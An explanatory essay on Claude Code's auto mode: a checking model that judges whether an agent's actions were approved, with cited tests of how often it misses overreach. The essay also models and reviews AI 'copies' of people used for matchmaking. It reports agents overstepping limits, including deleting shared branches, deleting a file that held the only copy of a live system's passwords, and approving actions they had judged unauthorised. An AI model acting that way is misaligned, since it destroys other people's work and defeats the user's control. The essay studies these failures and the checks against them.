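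A general request does not count as explicit approval. "Clean up the repo" does not permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" can, because it names the command that does so. An approval normally covers one action, and the agent can treat it as a standing rule only if the user gave it as one. A prohibition such as "don't push" lasts until the user lifts it, even if the agent believes the reason for it no longer applies. The model that checks the agent's actions rereads the conversation each time instead of storing these limits, so it can lose one when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Users who need a guarantee have to write a formal rule.

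When the checking model blocks something, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

### "Clean up old branches"

One of Anthropic's examples, taken from its own record of agent mistakes, involves branches. These are separate versions of a project that let programmers work on a change without disturbing everyone else. A branch may be local, on one person's computer, or remote, on a server that a team shares. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the remote branches, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

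The user might have meant only local branches. They might have meant remote ones too, but only their own or only those already merged into the main branch. "Old" could mean a month old or a year old. The user probably had a rule for which branches to keep, but the request contained almost none of it.

Auto mode would let the agent list the branches, because that only reads information, but it would send the deletion to the checking model. A default rule blocks the deletion because the branches existed before the session and the user did not name them. No exception applies, since the agent did not create the branches. The user's request mentions branches and cleaning up, but not the server or any particular branch, so the checking model should block the deletion.

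By the rules in Anthropic's documentation, different messages should have these results when the agent proposes to delete a remote branch called "login-fix":

| What the user wrote | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | Blocked | It names neither the server nor the branch |
| "You can delete remote branches" | Blocked | It names a kind of action but no particular branch |
| "Delete the remote branch login-fix" | Allowed | It names the action and the branch |
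| "Delete the remote branch old-search" | Blocked | The approval covers a different branch |

The block may have saved a colleague's work if the user didn't want the remote branches deleted, and if they did, they only need to send one more message. A narrow reading is therefore sensible even when the broad one is more likely to be right.

Without such a check, a similar request can do serious damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues casually asked Claude Code to clean up a folder of five files. Some were rubbish, but one held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The agent deleted all five. It would still have passed a test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone.

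### Reading too much into consent

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode's whole procedure on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases of overreach, in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Auto mode missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be from 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest kind to catch.

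The quick first stage of the check, used alone, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. The second stage, in which the checking model reasons step by step, removed nearly all the unnecessary blocks but also reversed some correct ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of changes waiting for a colleague's review), and the checking model treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history. In others, it relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the checking model's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

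Anthropic calls 17% a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reads every command carefully. It still recommends that users review important changes to live systems themselves. The testers caught 13.6%, which suggests that few people are careful enough for auto mode to be a regression, although many probably think they are.

### Limits that the user never stated

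An outside test found much higher error rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and two competing products 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs on a shared computer or deleting old files. Each task had an answer key listing what the agent was allowed to change, but the requests often left part of this out. For instance, one asked the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments without saying to delete only the user's own.

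Claude Code's checking model let through 13 of the 24 actions (54%) that went beyond what the answer key permitted, and blocked 37% of the permitted ones. OpenAI's Codex let through 93% of the forbidden actions, and Alibaba's Qwen Code let through 80%. None of the three was reliably more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so most were not failures of judgment. Yang and colleagues then stated the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, in one sentence added to each request, and had the products judge the same actions again.

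| Claude Code's checking model | Original request | With the limits stated |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions allowed | 67% | 8% |
| Permitted actions blocked | 42% | 2% |

The 67% differs from the earlier 54% because the checking model gave inconsistent answers. In three rounds with the original requests, it allowed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions. When a request does not specify limits, the verdict can depend partly on chance.

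Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checking models. When the three products repeated all 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, none proposed a forbidden action. Claude Code left everything in the correct final state in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. Using a stronger checking model had not helped nearly as much.

The requests were vague on purpose, so these error rates do not describe ordinary use. The added sentences came from the answer key and left nothing out, and nobody tested whether users could write equally complete ones. Users may not be able to, since the students in Bond and colleagues' study listed only about half of their own objectives.

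Even complete limits do not help if the checking model cannot identify what a command affects. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and Claude Code's checking model does not receive the list that shows whose job it is. Yang and colleagues separately had several models follow the same checking procedure with the limits stated. The models missed 60% of forbidden cancellations without such lists and 4% with them.

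An agent can also recognise a limit without enforcing it. Codex rates how clearly the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one round where the limits were stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, usually because they seemed small or reversible. It had correctly judged that the user had not agreed, but it treated a low risk of harm as a substitute for agreement.

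### A shared policy or a personal one

Claude Code's default rules are the same for everyone, whereas Hedwig tries to learn a separate policy for each user. A shared policy can draw on many users' sessions, which helps because serious overreach is rare. Anthropic assembled only 52 real cases even with a whole company's sessions to draw on. A single user's history would contain almost no such cases and hundreds of approvals that reveal little. A shared policy also works from the first day, when an agent that learns from its user has the least data.

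A coding agent that deletes a remote branch or cancels a job on a shared computer can destroy a colleague's work. The user may not mind that risk, but the colleague bears it too, so even a perfect model of the user's wishes would be the wrong guide to whether the agent should go ahead.

People differ in how closely they want to supervise an agent. When Shukla and colleagues surveyed 21 experienced programmers, 11 preferred to check the work at important milestones, two preferred to check only when something risky or unexpected happened, and eight preferred neither. A gap in shared default rules can also do more harm than one user's careless approval of a bad command, because it affects everyone who relies on those rules.

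The defaults can also change. In March, Anthropic listed sending code directly to a project's main version among the actions that auto mode blocked. According to its current documentation, auto mode allows this in the project the user is working on. The change spares many users an unnecessary block, but anyone who relied on the block must notice that it is gone and write a rule to replace it. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to interrupt users less. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

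Yang and colleagues' results suggest separating general rules from details specific to a user or task. Rules about force-pushing or deleting data can be the same for everyone, but they cannot specify whose files or which part of a project a task covers. Most of the forbidden actions in the test broke unstated limits on a task's scope. Claude Code lets users add such details in writing, and it can draft some of them from the project's files and the commands the agent has run. The draft can include which servers a team uses, but probably not what the user means by "old".

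Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This reduces interruptions, but it makes the agent less likely to ask about a limit that only the user knows.

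## Matching people through AI copies of them

Auto mode checks one proposed action at a time. An agent that searches on someone's behalf may compare thousands of flights, job applicants or possible partners, and an option can rank first because the agent overestimates it. The larger the pool, the more the agent tends to overestimate the top-ranked option.

An AI copy is a language model that uses someone's personal data to talk and choose as that person would. In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Annie Liang (2025) studies an extreme case in which a platform makes a copy of every user and matches the people whose copies are most compatible. According to *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating* (2026), dating platforms are adding conversational agents faster than evidence about users' attitudes accumulates.

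### The best-looking of 1,000 options

A simpler calculation shows how a large search affects errors. Suppose each option has a true value V for the user, but the agent sees only a score S = V + E, where E is the agent's error. V and E are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is about 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the highest score averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the scores, so on average half of any score is value. The winning option therefore has an expected true value of only 2.3.

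The errors average out to zero over all 1,000 options, but the agent picks the option with the highest score, and an option is more likely to score highest if its error is positive. A score of 4.6 is about 200 times as likely to come from a true value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3 as from a true value of 4.6 and no error.

The agent still made the best choice it could, since no other option had a higher expected value. A person who examined ten random options without error would get 1.54 on average, and would need to examine about 56 to reach 2.3. Enlarging the agent's pool to a million would raise its result to 3.4. More generally, if scores and true values have a correlation of ρ,

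expected true value of the winner = ρ × expected highest of n standard normal numbers

and ρ is 0.71 in this example.

The real errors in an agent's model of a traveller can be worse than independent errors. The cheapest of 1,000 flights is often cheap because of something the model leaves out, such as the misery of a 27-hour layover, so searching for low fares will favour the flights the model is wrong about.

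### People as points in space

Liang describes a person by k numerical attributes, such as curiosity, punctuality and style of humour, so each person is a point in k-dimensional space. The person looking for a match, here called the searcher, is at the origin. Everyone else is at a random point Xᵢ, drawn uniformly from the ball of radius 1 around the searcher.

The searcher wants someone similar, and the payoff from a match with person i is

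payoff = −‖Xᵢ‖

where ‖Xᵢ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between them. A perfect match has a payoff of 0, and the worst possible match −1.

A copy is the person's true point plus noise:

searcher's copy = ε₀ᵢ

copy of person i = Xᵢ + εᵢ₀

Each ε adds a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance σ² to every attribute. The errors are independent of each other and of the people's true attributes.

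The searcher can meet m random people in person and choose the closest, or use the platform. There, their copy meets n other copies, and the platform matches the searcher with the person whose copy is closest to their own. Either way, the payoff depends on the true distance between the two people.

For example, with one attribute, the searcher's true position might be 0 and their copy's 0.10. Eva is at 0.20 but her copy is at 0.45, while Finn is at 0.50 and his copy is at 0.15. The platform picks Finn because his copy is closer to the searcher's copy, although Eva herself is much closer to the searcher.

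### Why a perfect match between copies is not enough

Liang's first main result is that for any number of attributes and any amount of noise, some finite number of in-person meetings gives a better expected match than searching infinitely many AI copies.

The case of one attribute shows why. The closest of m people met in person is at an average distance of 1/(m + 1), which gets as small as one likes. On the platform, the best possible outcome is a copy in exactly the same place as the searcher's. But that only means that the errors happened to cancel the true difference:

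Xᵢ = ε₀ᵢ − εᵢ₀

The true distance is then the size of this combined error Z, whose variance is 2σ². Since nobody is more than 1 away, the average distance is the average of |Z| over cases where |Z| is at most 1. With σ = 0.05, this is about 0.056. Seventeen meetings give an average distance of 1/18, or just under 0.056, which is slightly smaller than the distance with an unlimited supply of copies.

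The same argument works with more attributes, with ‖Z‖ in place of |Z|. It requires proof that closer copies belong, on average, to closer people, because otherwise a perfect match between copies might not be the platform's best outcome. Liang proves this for the case where people are uniformly distributed and errors are normally distributed.

The limit exists because a perfect match is possible in this model. In the calculation with 1,000 options, a better option was always possible, so a larger pool kept raising the expected value of the winner.

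### Why two meetings can be enough

The second result is that, with enough attributes, two meetings in person beat the platform however many copies it searches. This is because people close to the searcher become rarer as attributes are added. With k attributes, the share of people within distance r of the searcher is rᵏ. With one attribute, half of all people are within 0.5. With 100, only about one person in 38,000 is within 0.9, so nearly everyone is close to the maximum distance of 1.

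A single random person is at an average distance of k/(k + 1). Meeting another and choosing the closer one reduces this by

k / ((2k + 1)(k + 1))

which is about 1/(2k) when k is large. Liang proves that the platform's advantage over a single random person shrinks faster than 1/k. For large k it is roughly 1/(2σ²k²), so doubling the number of attributes halves the benefit of the extra meeting but cuts the benefit of unlimited copies to about a quarter. At some point the extra meeting must be worth more.

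Where that point lies depends heavily on the noise. Liang's formulas give these figures for the number of meetings needed to beat an unlimited pool of copies:

| Attributes | Noise of σ = 0.05 | Noise of σ = 0.224 (σ² = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 3 |
| 5 | About 8,500 | 6 |
| 10 | About 2.5 million | 4 |
| 600 | 2 | 2 |

With the noisier copies, two meetings are enough to do at least as well as the platform when there are 24 or more attributes. With the more accurate copies, two meetings are enough only when there are about 600 or more attributes, and with ten attributes the platform does far better than any number of dates a person could go on.

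When the pool of copies is limited, two meetings start to beat a search of the copies at a lower number of attributes. In Liang's simulation with 10,000 copies, this happens at about 150 attributes. The April 2025 version of the paper gives the simulation's noise as σ² = 0.05, but the results fit σ = 0.05 much better. With one attribute, the average distance in the simulation is 0.055, while the formula gives 0.25 at σ² = 0.05. Liang revised the paper in January 2026 and kept both main results.

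Meeting two people is only slightly better than using the platform, though. With 150 attributes, a random person is at an average distance of 0.993 and the better of two is at 0.990, so neither method does much better than picking someone at random.

### What the result depends on

As the number of attributes k grows, the noise on each attribute stays the same (σ = 0.224), but people differ less on each one because their attributes must fit inside a ball of radius 1. The standard deviation of an attribute across people falls from 0.58 when k is 1 to 0.08 when k is 150. A copy is therefore fairly accurate with one attribute and mostly noise with 150.

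Suppose instead that the errors shrank along with the differences, for example with σ² = 0.1/k. By Liang's formula, the match from an unlimited pool would then be at a distance of at most about 0.45 for any k, and two meetings would no longer be enough to beat it. But when k is large, a pool of realistic size would almost never contain anyone that close. Whether fixed noise is realistic depends on whether the extra attributes are, say, 150 unrelated facts that a platform has to learn separately, or whether a few core traits predict most of them, in which case the person effectively has only a few dimensions. Liang cites studies of attraction and relationships which suggest that compatibility does not reduce to a few traits.

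The model also assumes that a meeting reveals exactly how compatible two people are. Liang argues that people know whose company they enjoy, even when they can't explain why. But a first date may be less informative. If meetings were as noisy as copies, meeting m people would be the same as searching m copies. Liang proves that a larger pool of copies always gives a better expected match, so the platform would then produce better matches on average whenever its pool was larger than the number of people someone could meet.

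More accurate copies also help. For any fixed number of attributes, the distance to the platform's best match approaches zero as σ approaches zero, whereas enlarging the pool helps only up to a limit.

### Using copies to draw up a shortlist

A platform could also use the copies only to suggest people to meet. In the calculation with 1,000 options, suppose the agent shows the user the ten options it scores highest, and the user evaluates those ten without error and picks the best. The expected true value of the user's choice is about 3.0, compared with 2.3 for taking the agent's top choice and 1.54 for examining ten random options. An agent that made no errors would reach 3.24, so a short final check by the user recovers most of the value lost to the agent's errors.

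Liang expects shortlists to help less when people have very many attributes. The platform's best match then resembles a random person, and Liang conjectures that a shortlist would resemble a random group. In that case, the searcher would do better to meet one more person than to use the platform. This objection does not apply when people have few attributes or the copies are accurate, and a shortlist is then a sensible way to divide the work.

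### People whom the platform knows well

Some users give a platform far more data than others. Liang extends the model to two equally large groups whose members are equally compatible with the searcher but whose copies differ in accuracy. With an unlimited pool, the match is always more likely to come from the group with the more accurate copies.

The size of this advantage depends on the number of attributes. If the noise variance is 0.05 for the searcher and the well-documented group and 0.10 for the other group, Liang's formula gives the well-documented group 51% of the matches with two attributes, 70% with ten and 93% with 20. A copy has to match the searcher's copy almost exactly to be chosen, and extra noise makes such a close match less likely.

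Favoring people with better AI copies benefits the searcher, because those matches are closer on average. It disadvantages people who share little about themselves, because the platform passes over them even when they would suit the searcher equally well.

### How accurate real copies are

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, made copies of 1,052 US adults. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and views, then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model read the interview and the survey answers, apart from those it had to predict, and answered as that person. The November 2026 version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5. For 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the results were:

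| Prediction | Share of the person's answers it matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Copy with demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Copy with the interview | 69.4% |
| Copy with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again, so 79.5% agreement is a fairer target for their AI copies than 100%. The best copies closed about two-thirds of the gap between always predicting the most common answer and reaching that target.

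The extra information did not help with the games, in which people decided things like how much money to share. The average error was 0.29 for copies with the interview and surveys, 0.27 for copies with demographic facts only, and 0.21 for the people themselves two weeks later. A copy that reproduces someone's opinions well may therefore predict their decisions about money poorly, and those decisions are closer than opinions to what people delegate.

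A tougher test gave much worse results. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each copy its person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared copies and people in 19 new studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people and their copies averaged 0.20. On a measure where 1 means identical answers, the copies scored 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no personal information and 0.629 for random answers. The main results came from GPT-4.1, but newer models did no better.

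For matching, the correlation is the more useful number, because it measures how well copies capture differences between people. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 on survey questions with ordered answers. If compatibility scores had the same correlation with true compatibility, the highest-scoring of 1,000 people would have an expected true compatibility 0.64 × 3.24 = 2.1 standard deviations above average, about the same as the best of 32 people met in person. With a correlation of 0.20, it would be 0.65 standard deviations above average, which is worse than the best of three. Nobody has shown that compatibility scores would have either correlation, but the difference between the two results shows how much the quality of a match depends on the quality of the copies.

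The errors also made the copies more alike, whereas the independent noise in Liang's model spreads them apart. Peng and colleagues found that the copies varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and that their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they copied. Two such copies may get along because they are both largely the same language model. The copies were also more accurate for people with more education and income, even though everyone had answered the same questions. Giving a platform equal data about everyone may therefore not remove the advantage that Liang describes.

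An AI copy can sound like a person without making the choices that person would make. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a copy of one member of their team from ten years of personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the copy and the real person at the same time, and 13 identified the real one, which is not reliably better than guessing. A convincing conversation could lead users to trust a copy's judgment more than its accuracy warrants.

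In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) tested simulated dates against data from real speed dates. They had a language model play both people in each pair and rate how well the conversation went. They measured how often a pair that had really matched scored higher than a pair that had not, where guessing would give 50%. With only the information people had provided before their dates, the simulations reached 60% and an ordinary statistical formula reached 61%, so simulating the conversations gave no measurable advantage over the formula. Similarity between two people's profiles reached only 54%, which casts some doubt on Liang's assumption that the best match is the most similar person.
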